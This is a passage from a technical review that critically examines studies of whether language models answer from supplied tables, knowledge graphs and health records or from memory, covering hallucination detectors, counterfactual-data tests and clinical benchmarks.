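Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that ReDeEP linked its scores to hallucination without checking that they measure the use of context or memory. Their own context measure is closer to an experiment, because they replace the relevant documents with random ones and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If the probabilities barely change, the model was not using the documents.

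One group of researchers estimates how much a model relies on remembered facts by measuring how late in its layers the final prediction emerges. In all four models they tested, it emerged later when the model wrote text from structured data than when it summarised news. They had expected this and treat it as support for the measure. But the prediction could also emerge late because the model needed more layers to find the right field in a record.

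Fouilhé and colleagues report a more serious problem for the idea of fixed copying heads. A 2025 study by Li and co-workers, who built the ParaConflict dataset, found that heads that promote the context and heads that promote memory can switch roles when the conflict between context and memory changes slightly. The combined effect of several interventions was also not simply the sum of their separate effects. A repair that amplifies the same heads for every prompt, as Sun and colleagues' does, may therefore fail on prompts unlike those used to choose the heads.

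The idea that the choice between the remembered and the supplied answer happens late in the network has held up better. Using the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the preference for one capital or the other became clear only in the second half of the network, in every model family. This finding does not show that feed-forward layers make the choice.

### Databases that contradict common knowledge

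Researchers can write false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, into whole databases. This tests whether a model answers from memory instead of the supplied data, and it requires no theory of how the model works internally.

Suppose a model takes its answer from the table for a share $r$ of the questions. For the rest it answers from memory, which is right about the real world with probability $m$. If it makes no other errors, then

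$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}=r+(1-r)\,m,\qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{altered}}=r$$

If a model reads the table on 80% of questions ($r=0.8$) and remembers the original answer on half of the rest ($m=0.5$), its accuracy is 90% on the original table and 80% on the altered one. The model ignores the table on 20% of questions, but on the original table half of those failures still produce correct answers. The 10-point gap between the two accuracies therefore also understates how often the model ignores the table.

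In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) applied this design to a football database. They swapped facts such as capitals, stadiums and players' citizenship between entries, shifted dates and heights slightly, and left the links between tables intact. A program computed the right answers to 214 questions for each version of the database. They prompted the models to use only the tables, and GPT-4o judged each answer together with its explanation.

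GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on the original and altered data when the answer was in a single row. It scored 10.1 points lower on the altered data when it had to connect several tables, and 18.9 points lower when it also had to compare records or order them by date. Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.6 points lower on single rows and 20.3 points lower on connected tables. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did best on the hardest questions, with 94.6% on the original data and 89.2% on the altered data.

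Each level has only 61 to 79 questions, so Gemini's drop amounts to four answers and GPT-5.4-Mini's largest drop to 14. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge as reasoning gets harder. A simpler possibility is that harder questions use more altered values, and a model can make an error on each one. With a 5% risk of error per value, a model would make an error in 14% of questions with three altered values. The 61 lookup questions are too few to rule out a 5% risk.

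An accuracy drop alone does not prove that memory was the cause. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that changed, and many of these explanations relied on real-world facts instead of the table. A count of the wrong answers that exactly matched the original value would be more convincing.

When Fouilhé and colleagues tested models with prompts that contradicted remembered facts, the models gave the remembered answer in 30% of cases for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters. The average across six kinds of fact was 24%. Some of the remaining answers matched neither the prompt nor the remembered fact.

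A low rate of remembered answers can also mean that the model did not know the facts. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without conflicting data. Larger models gave remembered answers more often, partly because they knew more. Rephrasing the question changed the rate by up to 95 percentage points in one model (the paper's abstract gives 80), so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is to the supplied data.

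Kochelka and colleagues found that altering the triples had only a small effect on faithfulness scores. Their models described the data instead of answering questions about it, which may make copying easier.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) scores whether an answer was read from the graph or recalled from the model's memory, without changing any facts. An answer gets 1 point if it comes entirely from a query on the graph, 0.5 if the model combines query results with its own knowledge, and 0 if the model answers from memory alone. This works when software runs the query and records the result, so it cannot classify an answer that a model produces directly from a flattened table.

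These altered facts concern well-known countries, clubs and companies. In a health record, the supplied data competes instead with the typical values a model has learned. Testing for this would mean replacing an ordinary potassium reading with an unusual one, which is also a useful audit step.

### The FactKG study

Even with a large dataset, it can be unclear whether a model's answers come from the supplied data or from remembered facts. FactKG contains 108,675 claims about facts in DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. A system must decide whether the graph supports or refutes each claim. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) compares several ways of doing this.

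BERT, an early bidirectional language model, reached 92.68% accuracy after training on claims paired with flattened triples. Graph neural networks, which pass information along a graph's edges, reached about 70%, and a classifier that used 29 hand-made features, such as the number of connections in the graph, reached 66.54%. A model can therefore reach high accuracy with flattened triples. But the 26-point gap between BERT and the feature-based classifier does not measure how much better flattened text works than graph structure, because the hand-made features barely describe what a claim says.

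BERT's score does not show that it relied on the triples either. In a smaller experiment, BERT was trained on 9,645 claims, each with ten randomly chosen triples. Full graphs average more than 50 triples, so the random ten must often have missed the relevant ones, yet BERT reached 73.48% on the original test set. It may have learned partly from the wording of the claims.

Upadhyay and colleagues examined memory more directly with 300 claims and two commercial models. One prompt contained only the claim, and the other added the triples.

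| Model | Claim only | Claim and triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.67% | 84.33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.67% | 84.00% |

Adding the triples corrected 49 of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong answers and made 21 of its right answers wrong. Another 203 answers were right both with and without the triples. These make up four-fifths of the model's 252 correct answers with triples, and we cannot tell from them whether it used the graph or its memory. Not every correct answer without triples came from memory either, because a system that always chose "refuted" would score 59%.

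More than half of GPT-4.1-mini's net gain from the triples came from claims that a certain relation exists, such as "Mo Courtney had a religion". Such obscure facts are easier to find in the graph than to recall from memory. On claims that require several linked facts, accuracy was 73.03% with or without the triples. The graphs reached only one step from each entity in the claim, so some may have lacked a necessary link.

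The longer prompt added worked examples of reasoning from evidence as well as the triples, so the examples could have contributed to the gain. With triples, GPT-4.1-mini was right on 94% of refuted claims but only 70% of supported ones. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that absence is easier to detect than presence. But by these figures the model answered "refuted" for about 68% of the claims, so it may just have favoured that answer.

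When given triples, the model cited some of them in every response, 6.3 on average, and the researchers take this as confirmation that it engaged with the evidence. But the prompt had asked for citations, and the researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that a citation does not prove faithful grounding. A better test would be to change the decisive triple so that the correct verdict flips, because a model that used the triple would then change its verdict, while one that relied on memory would not.

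### When the data is wrong

A model that always followed its input would repeat every error in it. If a clerk types a potassium level of 5.9 as 59, knowledge of which values are physically possible helps the model detect the error. Fouilhé and colleagues make a similar point about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a model's input. Models should resist false statements planted this way but still accept real news. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has learned that Argentina are the champions, so the prompt has to supply the fact that Spain now hold the title.

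In the tests on capitals, the prompts include the claim that London is the capital of Poland but no instruction to accept it, so "Warsaw" is a reasonable answer. In Wang and Liu's test, the prompt includes an instruction to use only the tables, so answering from memory is clearly an error.

Models can also make mistakes by using their memory too little. *InterpDetect* (2025), a hallucination detector based on ReDeEP, cites evidence that models rely too heavily on retrieved text even when their own knowledge would complement it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes tasks in which a model has to override one remembered fact and use another. If an altered table moves a club to Peru and the question asks for the capital of the club's country, the model has to take "Peru" from the table and, unless the table also lists capitals, recall "Lima" from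 memory.

For a health record, the safest response to the typing error is "59 mmol/L as recorded, which is not a plausible value". This preserves the recorded value and uses the model's memory only for the warning. Silently changing 59 to 5.9 might produce the true value, but the doctor would not learn that the record needs correcting, and a model that makes such changes could also erase a real but unusual reading.

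## Two internal measures of failure on flattened knowledge graphs

Flattened knowledge graphs are convenient for detecting when a model stops using its input, because a researcher can work out exactly which supplied facts lead from the question to the answer. Li and colleagues defined two measures for this purpose. *Structural Shortcut Reliance* (SSR) measures how much the model's attention favours the facts that link question to answer, and the *Semantic Alignment Score* (SAS) measures how closely the model's answer resembles the supplied facts when both are represented as vectors. The researchers propose that hallucinated answers have high SSR, low SAS or both.

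The 5,000 film questions put to Llama-2-7B are one-hop questions, each answered by a single fact. The study also covers two-hop questions, which need a chain of two facts (from a director to a film, then from the film to its genre), as well as 2,000 questions from WTQ and two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. An earlier version, a December 2025 preprint, covers only the one-hop questions and calls SSR Path Reliance Degree (PRD). Some of the preprint's details and results change how one should read the conference paper.

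### Linking facts and supporting facts

Both measures depend on how the researchers chose the facts in each prompt:

1. They matched the words of the question to entities in the graph and searched for the shortest paths from those entities to the right answers. The triples on these paths are the linking facts.
2. They added neighbouring triples, favouring those that touch a path, the question or the answer, until the prompt had 20.
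3. They marked some triples as supporting facts. These are the linking facts plus neighbours of informative kinds, such as a film's director or genre, with at most three neighbours per entity.
4. They told the model to return only the answers, each after the prefix "ans:".

According to the preprint, a one-hop question typically had two to four linking facts, so most of the prompt was neighbouring material.

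In simplified form, SSR is the attention on the linking facts minus the attention on everything else:

$$\mathrm{SSR}=\frac{1}{|G|\,L\,M}\sum_{t\in G}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\sum_{j\in S}\alpha^{l,m}_{t,j}-\sum_{j\notin S}\alpha^{l,m}_{t,j}\Big)$$

Here $G$ is the set of generated tokens, $L$ the number of layers, $M$ the number of heads per layer and $S$ the set of tokens in the linking facts. SSR is 1 if all attention goes to the linking facts and −1 if none does.

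SAS is an average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

$$\mathrm{SAS}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}\cos\big(h_t^{L-1},\,e\big)$$

The hidden state $h_t^{L-1}$ comes from the second-to-last layer, and $e$ stands for the vector of the supporting facts.

The invented patient serves as a toy example. The question is what the potassium was on 2 March, and the model has only two heads:

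| Fact | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2_March potassium 5.9 (linking fact) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2_March creatinine 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 9_March potassium 4.1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 9_March creatinine 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 |

The linking fact receives 0.70 of the attention and the other facts 0.30, so SSR is 0.40.

For SAS, suppose vectors have two numbers instead of thousands and the supporting facts have the vector (1, 0). If the model writes "5.9" as two tokens with the states (4, 3) and (3, 4), their similarities to the facts are 0.8 and 0.6, so SAS is 0.7. If it writes a remembered "4.0" with the states (3, 4) and (0, 1), the similarities are 0.6 and 0, so SAS is 0.3. The SAS of a misbound "4.1" is harder to predict. This value is a potassium reading from the same record, so its states could be about as similar to the facts as those of the right answer.

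The toy example also raises doubt about whether "shortcut" is the right word. The model needs only the linking fact, so a model that read the record perfectly and ignored everything irrelevant would have an SSR of 1. Li and colleagues interpret a high SSR as over-reliance on structural cues at the expense of wider evidence. That makes sense if the neighbouring facts help answer the question, but a film's genre doesn't help establish its release year.

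### Small differences across many answers

On the one-hop questions, hallucinated answers had higher SSR and lower SAS than truthful ones, and both differences were statistically significant. With 5,000 answers, however, even a tiny difference can reach significance. In the preprint, the correlation with the label "hallucinated" or "truthful" has a magnitude of 0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS. Squaring these shows that SSR accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in the label and SAS for about 2%.

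The preprint also gives effect sizes of 0.18 for SSR and 0.60 for SAS, measured as the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, an effect of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer has a higher SSR than a randomly chosen truthful one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent figure for SAS is about 66%. SAS therefore distinguishes the two groups moderately well and SSR barely does, at least on these questions.

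The differences were in the same direction in other tests. The table below gives the average scores of truthful and hallucinated answers. ComplexWebQuestions is a set of general questions that need up to four linked facts. For this set and the three-hop questions, the conference paper gives averages only for SSR.

| Questions | SSR, truthful | SSR, hallucinated | SAS, truthful | SAS, hallucinated |
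|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, films | 0.701 | 0.793 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| Three-hop, films | 0.642 | 0.734 | – | – |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 0.523 | 0.595 | – | – |
| WTQ | 0.493 | 0.563 | 0.537 | 0.486 |

Li and colleagues found the same directions in both Qwen3 models, but they report only significance levels, not rates, so the strength of the effect in these newer models is unknown. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, since it recurs across five datasets and several models. It may still have a mundane explanation, and the breakdown by groups of answers suggests a few.

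### Four groups of answers

To see how the measures work together, Li and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups by whether each score was high or low. For the one-hop questions they split at the medians, 0.727 for SSR and 0.374 for SAS. These are the hallucination rates:

| SSR | SAS | One-hop, films | Two-hop, films | WTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
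| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

On all three datasets, answers with low SSR and high SAS had the lowest error rate, and the group with the highest error rate had low SAS. Li and colleagues conclude that SAS is a reliable sign of whether a model will hallucinate, whereas SSR affects only the form of the failure.

The table only weakly supports the first half of that conclusion and contradicts part of it. On two-hop questions, SSR matters more than SAS. Moving from low to high SSR raises the error rate by 22 points when SAS is high and by 36 points when it is low. Moving from high to low SAS raises it by 4 points when SSR is low and by 18 when it is high. The second-worst group on those questions has high SAS and an error rate of 36.4%, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that weak alignment is necessary for severe hallucination.

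SSR has a different problem, because a high value is associated with fewer errors on some questions and more on others. Among answers with low SAS, high SSR went with fewer errors on one-hop questions (10.9% against 22.2%) but far more on two-hop questions (54.4% against 18.4%). On three-hop questions, the worst group was again the one with low SSR and low SAS, so the reversal can't be explained by supposing that concentrating on a few facts is harmful only when the model has to connect several. A high SSR in a new system would therefore not show whether to expect more errors or fewer.

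The labels "high" and "low" also exaggerate the difference between the groups on the one-hop questions. The two high-SSR groups averaged 0.752 and 0.754, and the two low-SSR groups 0.701 and 0.707. If the weights on linking facts and on everything else add up to one, the high groups gave the linking facts about 88% of their attention and the low groups about 85%. Li and colleagues describe the low-SSR groups as having broad or diffuse attention, but by this estimate their attention was also concentrated on a handful of facts.

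### Counting linking facts

Some of the two-hop result could come from the number of linking facts rather than a shortcut in the model. SSR adds up attention over all the linking facts, so it rises when there are more of them. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 20 facts, 3 linking facts receive 15% of the attention and SSR is −0.70, while 12 linking facts receive 60% and SSR is 0.20.

Questions with many linking facts usually have many right answers, since each answer needs its own path. A longer list of answers is harder to complete, and an incomplete list is more likely to fall below the threshold for being counted as correct. The length of the list could therefore explain both high SSR and a high error rate. It would not explain why high SSR goes with fewer errors among one-hop answers with low SAS, so it is at best a partial explanation. A simple test would be to compare only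 questions with the same number of linking facts.

Llama-2-7B answered between 81% and 88% of WTQ questions wrong in every group, which mostly shows that it cannot do the task. The seven-point difference between its best and worst groups is therefore weak evidence about why a competent model makes an occasional mistake. GPT-4o did far better on WTQ in Dong and colleagues' tests, though they removed some questions and used a more lenient judge. Li and colleagues defined linking facts in WTQ as the triples that join a relevant column to the cell with the answer. This definition does not work for some table questions, which ask for a count or a difference that no cell contains.

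### Wrong, incomplete and hallucinated answers

Every analysis here depends on how answers are labeled. In the preprint, an answer counts as truthful if it matches the reference exactly or if its F1 with the reference is at least 0.3. All other answers count as hallucinations. This rule can accept wrong answers that partly overlap with the reference, and it can reject correct answers that are worded differently.

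Suppose the right answer to a question is ten films with two-word titles, and the model names only one of them. Its answer is fully supported by the supplied facts, with a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.1, so F1 is 0.18 and the answer counts as a hallucination. Now suppose the right answer is one film, and the model names it but adds two invented titles of the same length. Precision is one third and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5 and the answer counts as truthful. Labeling answers by F1 therefore counts a grounded but incomplete answer as a hallucination and can miss an answer that contains invented films.

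The labels may not be the same throughout the preprint, which describes exact match alone as the criterion for training the detector. The published hallucination rates are also inconsistent. If the four one-hop groups are about equal in size, the overall rate is about 12%, and under any median split it would be at least 8%. However, the preprint's effect sizes and test statistics together imply a rate of about 7%. The gap is too small to overturn the findings, but it suggests that the analyses used different labels or different sets of responses.

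A stricter study would separate unsupported answers from incomplete ones before comparing internal scores. Because the facts in this experiment are simple, a program could do most of the sorting by looking up each answer in the triples.

### Does SSR measure attention to the right facts?

The size of SSR is odd in itself. If the linking facts and the rest of the input together receive all the attention, then a median SSR of 0.727 means that the linking facts receive 86%:

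$$a-(1-a)=0.727\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx 0.86$$

That leaves 14% of the attention for the first token of the prompt, the instructions, the question and 16 or more other facts. This is hard to believe, because the first token often acts as an attention sink and receives more than 14% by itself.

Perhaps the software rescaled the weights so that only the facts counted. That would be reasonable, but SSR would then measure only how attention divides among the facts, and not how much they received in total. The way the prompts were built may also contribute. The preprint describes repeating existing triples when a question has too few neighbours to make up 20. If the repeated triples include linking facts, these take up more of the prompt and can attract more attention.

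Li and colleagues tested whether the order of the facts drives SSR. They shuffled all the triples except the linking facts, which stayed in place, and recalculated SSR. The old and new values had a rank correlation of 0.88, so the order of the other facts matters little. The test doesn't show whether SSR depends on where the linking facts are. If they usually come first in the list, SSR could partly measure a preference for early facts. Moving the linking facts would test this.

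In another check, they compared a minimal version of the supporting set with a larger one that included neighbouring facts. The direction of the difference stayed the same, and the average AUROC for SSR was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The measure is therefore stable, but its score is close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Does SAS measure feed-forward layers?

The conference paper links SSR to attention and SAS to feed-forward layers. Its abstract attributes low SAS to feed-forward representations that "fail to ground the provided knowledge", so that the model reverts to parametric memory. The formula does not support such a specific reading. Applying the sum from the first section layer by layer, the hidden state that SAS uses is

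$$h_t^{L-1}=h_t^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\big(a_t^{l}+f_t^{l}\big)$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $f$ what the feed-forward layers add. If a head copied a value from the wrong date, the copied vector would enter $h$ through $a$ and could lower SAS with every feed-forward layer working normally. The feed-forward layer of the last layer, meanwhile, does not enter the score at all, although Sun and colleagues found in *ReDeEP* that late feed-forward layers differed most between hallucinated and truthful text. To isolate these layers, a researcher would have to compute a score from the $f$ terms alone, or replace them with those from another run and watch the answer.

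SAS also risks being circular, because the supporting facts include the linking facts, which contain the right answer. SAS therefore partly measures whether the model's answer resembles the right answer, which the label also measures. When a model writes a name that appears nowhere in the facts, its late hidden states will probably differ from those of the facts because it is about to write, or has just written, a different name. Low SAS would then be a consequence of the wrong answer rather than its cause. If so, it is surprising that SAS separates the two groups so poorly.

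Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational in their limitations section and suggest interventions as future work. Two simple experiments would test the claim about memory:

- Ask each question again without any triples. If answers with low SAS come from memory, the model should often give the same wrong answer when it has nothing but memory to draw on.
- Change the linking fact, the same test that would have helped with FactKG. If SAS tracks the use of supplied facts, answers with high SAS should follow the change much more often than answers with low SAS.

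Neither experiment requires new theory or a large model, and the second could also test SSR. If a high SSR reflects a harmful shortcut, removing the irrelevant neighbours should make little difference to high-SSR answers, since the model was hardly using them.

### A detector built on the two measures

Li and colleagues built a hallucination detector. They collected answers from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to 37,500 one-hop questions, using 80% of the questions for training and 20% for validation. They then trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the label from the scores.

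The conference paper reports an AUC (the same quantity as AUROC) of 0.834 for Llama and 0.853 for Qwen. A separate test, which removes features to see what each contributes, has slightly different values of 0.8328 and 0.8506 for the complete detector. Here the two versions of the study disagree about what "complete" means:

| Features | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR only | 0.5502 | 0.5067 | Both |
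| SAS only | 0.6324 | 0.6331 | Both |
| SSR and SAS | 0.6574 | 0.6730 | Preprint |
| SSR, SAS and surface features | 0.8328 | 0.8506 | Preprint |
| SSR and SAS | 0.8328 | 0.8506 | Conference paper |

The surface features describe the answer's text, including its length, how repetitive it is, its average word length, whether it has the required "ans:" prefix, and how many commas and question marks it contains. In the preprint, these features account for most of the detector's performance. The conference paper leaves them out but reports the same score and recall to four decimal places (recall is 0.5223 for Llama and 0.5300 for Qwen).

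The matching figures suggest that both versions describe the same runs and that one description is wrong. The preprint may have listed features that the detector did not use, or the conference paper may have left out features that it did use. Retraining the detector on SSR and SAS alone would show which description is right. *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a form that accompanies the conference paper, says there was no search for better classifier settings because the proposed signals drive performance. This reason fits the conference paper's description but not the preprint's.

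The hallucination rates of the four groups allow a rough check. If the groups are about equal in size, a detector that knows only an answer's group, and ranks the groups by their error rates on one-hop questions, would have an AUC of about 0.66. This is close to the preprint's 0.6574 for the two measures. The match isn't proof, because a classifier that uses exact scores can find patterns that are lost when answers are sorted into four groups, and the two figures come from different samples of questions. But two weak measures would need an unusually strong interaction to reach 0.83 together, and the four groups show no sign of one.

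If the preprint's description is right, the detector may have learned mostly to recognize bad answers by their surface features. A long list with many commas has more chances to miss the reference, and an answer without the prefix has not followed the instructions. Such clues can be useful and take almost no computation. However, they have little to do with how a model processes a graph, and they would probably stop working if the prompt specified a different format. Neither version includes the most important comparison, with a detector that uses only the surface features.

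### Weak baselines

Li and colleagues compare the detector with six others. Three use the model's confidence, measured by its token probabilities, and three compare texts for similarity or contradiction. Embedding divergence, which measures the distance between text vectors, was the best of the six for Llama, with an AUC of 0.691. For Qwen, none had an AUC above 0.504.

The comparison was unfair to the text-based baselines. According to the preprint's appendix, they compared the answer with the *question*. The question "When did *Conspiracy* come out?" resembles the answers "2001" and "1994" about equally and contradicts neither. None of these three baselines had access to the supplied triples, whereas SSR and SAS depended on the triples and, through the linking facts, on the right answer. The researchers also handicapped the confidence measures by capping the token probabilities at 0.95,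 which erased differences among the most confident answers.

The baselines for Qwen also seem to come from a much smaller test. Their recall values include 0.9355 and 0.9677, which are 29 and 30 out of 31. The other scores for those two baselines fit a sample of exactly 500 answers with 31 hallucinations, whereas a fifth of the 37,500 questions is 7,500. The detector's recall of 0.5477 does not match any whole number out of 31, so the detector and the baselines probably ran on different answers. With only 31 hallucinations, a few cases either way would noticeably change a baseline's score.

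For Llama, two of the baseline F1 scores don't match the precision and recall reported with them. Maximum token probability, for example, has a precision of 0.132 and a recall of 0.440, which give an F1 of 0.20, not the printed 0.296. These errors don't affect the detector's own scores, but the comparison is not careful enough to support the claim that the detector "consistently outperforms" other methods. The comparison also omits ReDeEP, the closest existing method.

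### What the detector would do in use

As described, the detector cannot run in a working system because it needs the right answer in advance. A hospital asking a model for a potassium value, for example, would not have that answer. To calculate SSR, software must identify the facts that link the question to the right answer, and it does so by starting from that answer. SAS has the same requirement because the supporting facts include the linking facts and their neighbours.

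A developer could search for a path from the question to the model's own answer instead of to the right answer, but this would change what the measures mean. When the model's answer is wrong, the "linking facts" would be the facts that lead to that wrong answer, and high attention to them might indicate an error to which the original SSR would have given a low score. The published scores would not apply to the new version, so it would need its own evaluation.

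Even with the right answer available, the detector would miss nearly half of the hallucinations. For Llama, it has a precision of 0.563 and a recall of 0.517, so out of 100 hallucinations it would catch 52, miss 48 and raise about 40 false alarms. For Qwen, it would catch 55, miss 45 and raise about 83 false alarms.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. The Llama scores imply that about 7% of the validation answers were hallucinations, so there would be nearly 1,300 truthful answers for every 100 hallucinations, and 40 false alarms would be only about 3% of those truthful answers. Reviewers who checked only the flagged answers would find an error in more than half of them, compared with about 7% if they checked at random, but they would miss almost half of all the hallucinations. For medical records, the missed hallucinations matter more, because a missed error can do more harm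 than an unnecessary check.

A much simpler method can also check answers to one-hop questions. The right answer to "What was the potassium on 2 March?" has to appear in a triple that begins with 2 March and potassium, so a program that can identify the date and the test in the question can find that triple and compare its value with the model's answer. This would catch both the misbound 4.1 and the remembered 4.0, without needing the right answer in advance or access to the model's hidden states. An internal measure would be most useful where such a lookup fails, on questions that need inference or on free text, but the evidence for SSR and SAS does not cover those cases.

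## What models get wrong in flattened health records

A program can look up "potassium on 2 March" in the invented patient's record because each value there has a readable name and a date. Hospital records are harder to search. A structured health record contains coded diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, drug orders, procedures and visits, and many hospitals now exchange these entries in a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). Each entry, or resource, is a nested block of JSON that can point to other resources. In simplified form, the first potassium reading would look like this:

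```
{"resourceType": "Observation", "status": "final",
 "code": {"system": "LOINC", "code": "2823-3"},
 "effectiveDateTime": "2026-03-02T08:10",
 "valueQuantity": {"value": 5.9, "unit": "mmol/L"}}
```

A flattened health record may list a potassium test only as 2823-3, its code in LOINC, a standard catalogue of tests, so a model must recognize the code or find the name elsewhere. Some drug orders identify the drug only by a pointer to another resource, which holds its name.

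Records are also long. In the hospital data used in *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), a patient had about 9,000 resources on average, or roughly 3 million tokens of JSON. Software therefore has to select and condense a record before a model reads it. One simple method, used in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists event names under the time they happened. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) describes a Markdown summary with the last three values of each of 24 common measurements. The software that produces the summary adds default units, labels each value low, normal or high, and removes implausible values.

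Such a summary is easier to read but changes the data. A potassium of 5.9 disappears from it after three newer tests. A creatinine of 88 µmol/L is the same as 1.0 mg/dL, so a wrong default unit would turn a normal result into an impossible one, which the software might then delete. The labels do solve one earlier problem, because the word "high" in the text grounds the claim that potassium was too high, although the standard range may not suit every patient.

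### Tests that nobody ordered

A blank in a health record often means that a test was never done, not that its result was lost, and it does not mean zero. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) uses the example of lactate. Every patient has some in their blood, but no value is recorded unless someone orders the test. Analysts often fill these blanks with a placeholder such as −1, which a model could mistake for a reading.

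*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) shows a flattened record with "Not measured" in place of missing values. That is clearer, but a model can still draw conclusions from it. In one sample response, the model had been given an instruction meant to steer its judgement. It suggested that missing counts of two kinds of white blood cell might reflect stability or the lack of an infection, and called this a protective factor. The guess is reasonable, since doctors tend to order more tests for sicker patients, but nothing in the record supports it for this patient.

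*Unknown is not normal* (2026) proposes a stricter approach for clinical notes, in which a model marks each fact as present, explicitly absent or unknown, and ordinary code works out which risk scores are still possible. The same three labels would suit flattened tables, because "sodium: unknown" is hard to misread as "sodium: normal".

### Looking up, comparing and counting

Models rarely fail to find a single value in a short record. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested 17 models on 1,624 questions about the vital signs of 200 real emergency patients, each with 1 to 50 sets of readings. They wrote the same readings as JSON-like records, as sentences from one template, and in varied wording taken from real notes. The table gives accuracy for three of the models. "Compare" means finding when a reading was highest or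 lowest, or when it first crossed a threshold, and "count" means counting the readings that meet a condition.

| Model | Format | Look up | Calculate | Compare | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Records | 100% | 97.3% | 86.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 | Note wording | 98.8% | 93.5% | 72.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Records | 100% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Note wording | 96.3% | 92.5% | 83.0% | 71.6% |
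| Llama-3.1-8B | Records | 95.0% | 60.8% | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Note wording | 88.8% | 66.3% | 25.5% | 20.9% |

This resembles the results on graphs, where models found one fact easily but struggled with questions that depend on every line. A doctor who asks how often a patient's blood pressure fell too low is asking the second kind of question.

To find out why note wording led to more counting errors, Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature of the fixed template at a time. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the extra errors, while the order of the readings and the punctuation had little effect. A unit helps link a number to its test, since "mmHg" can only belong to a pressure.

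However, part of the drop may come from errors in the data. In a manual check of 100 texts in note wording, 96 had the right values. If each text was a single set of readings, about a third of patients with ten sets would have at least one wrong value, and one wrong value can change a count. This could also help explain why the drop was so much smaller for lookups than for counts.

Medical training did not reliably help. Meditron3, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 36.3% on comparisons in the record format, against 67.4% for Qwen2.5-7B itself. Two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on written reasoning outperformed the original Llama model.

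*EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) tested 20 models on tables from synthetic and real health records. On the synthetic records, Gemini 2.5 correctly answered every question about numeric trends and 92% of counting questions. GPT-4.1 scored 70% and 84% on the two trend tasks and 52% on counts. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90% on one trend task but only 8% on counts, so success with trends doesn't guarantee that a model has read every row. Each task had only 100 questions per dataset, and GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, which medical and technical reviewers then checked.

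### Current and stopped drugs

A record keeps old drug orders, so a list of every drug in it is not a list of what the patient takes. Each order has a status, such as active, completed, stopped or cancelled. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, asked five open models to list the active drugs of 200 synthetic patients, using four formats. A drug counted as correct only if its name matched the record exactly. These are the average F1 scores of three models:

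| Model | JSON | Markdown table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

Pator recommends sentences for models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the sentence format put the active drugs first, under the heading "Currently active medications", so the software had already separated current drugs from old ones. The result shows that this separation helps, and a table could provide it too. The JSON version also had an advantage, because it held at most 100 orders and always kept the active ones.

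Most of the drop in the largest model's timeline score probably comes from the strict matching rule, although Pator attributes it to trouble with dates. The model got a perfect score for 174 patients, zero for 25, and a partial score for one. If it had confused old and current orders, it would usually have gotten some drugs right, so more patients would have partial scores. Adding a code to every name would instead produce a zero, and most of the wrong names in this condition were real active drugs with a code attached.

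Omissions were more common than inventions. Pator reports that precision exceeded recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and format. The two were equal in the other five, including four in which a medical model produced nothing usable. With JSON, Mistral-7B left out hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug, for 34 of the 53 patients taking it. Its recall fell from 0.96 for patients with one active drug to 0.24 for those with eleven. Llama-3.3-70B showed no such decline.

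### Reading a record or querying it

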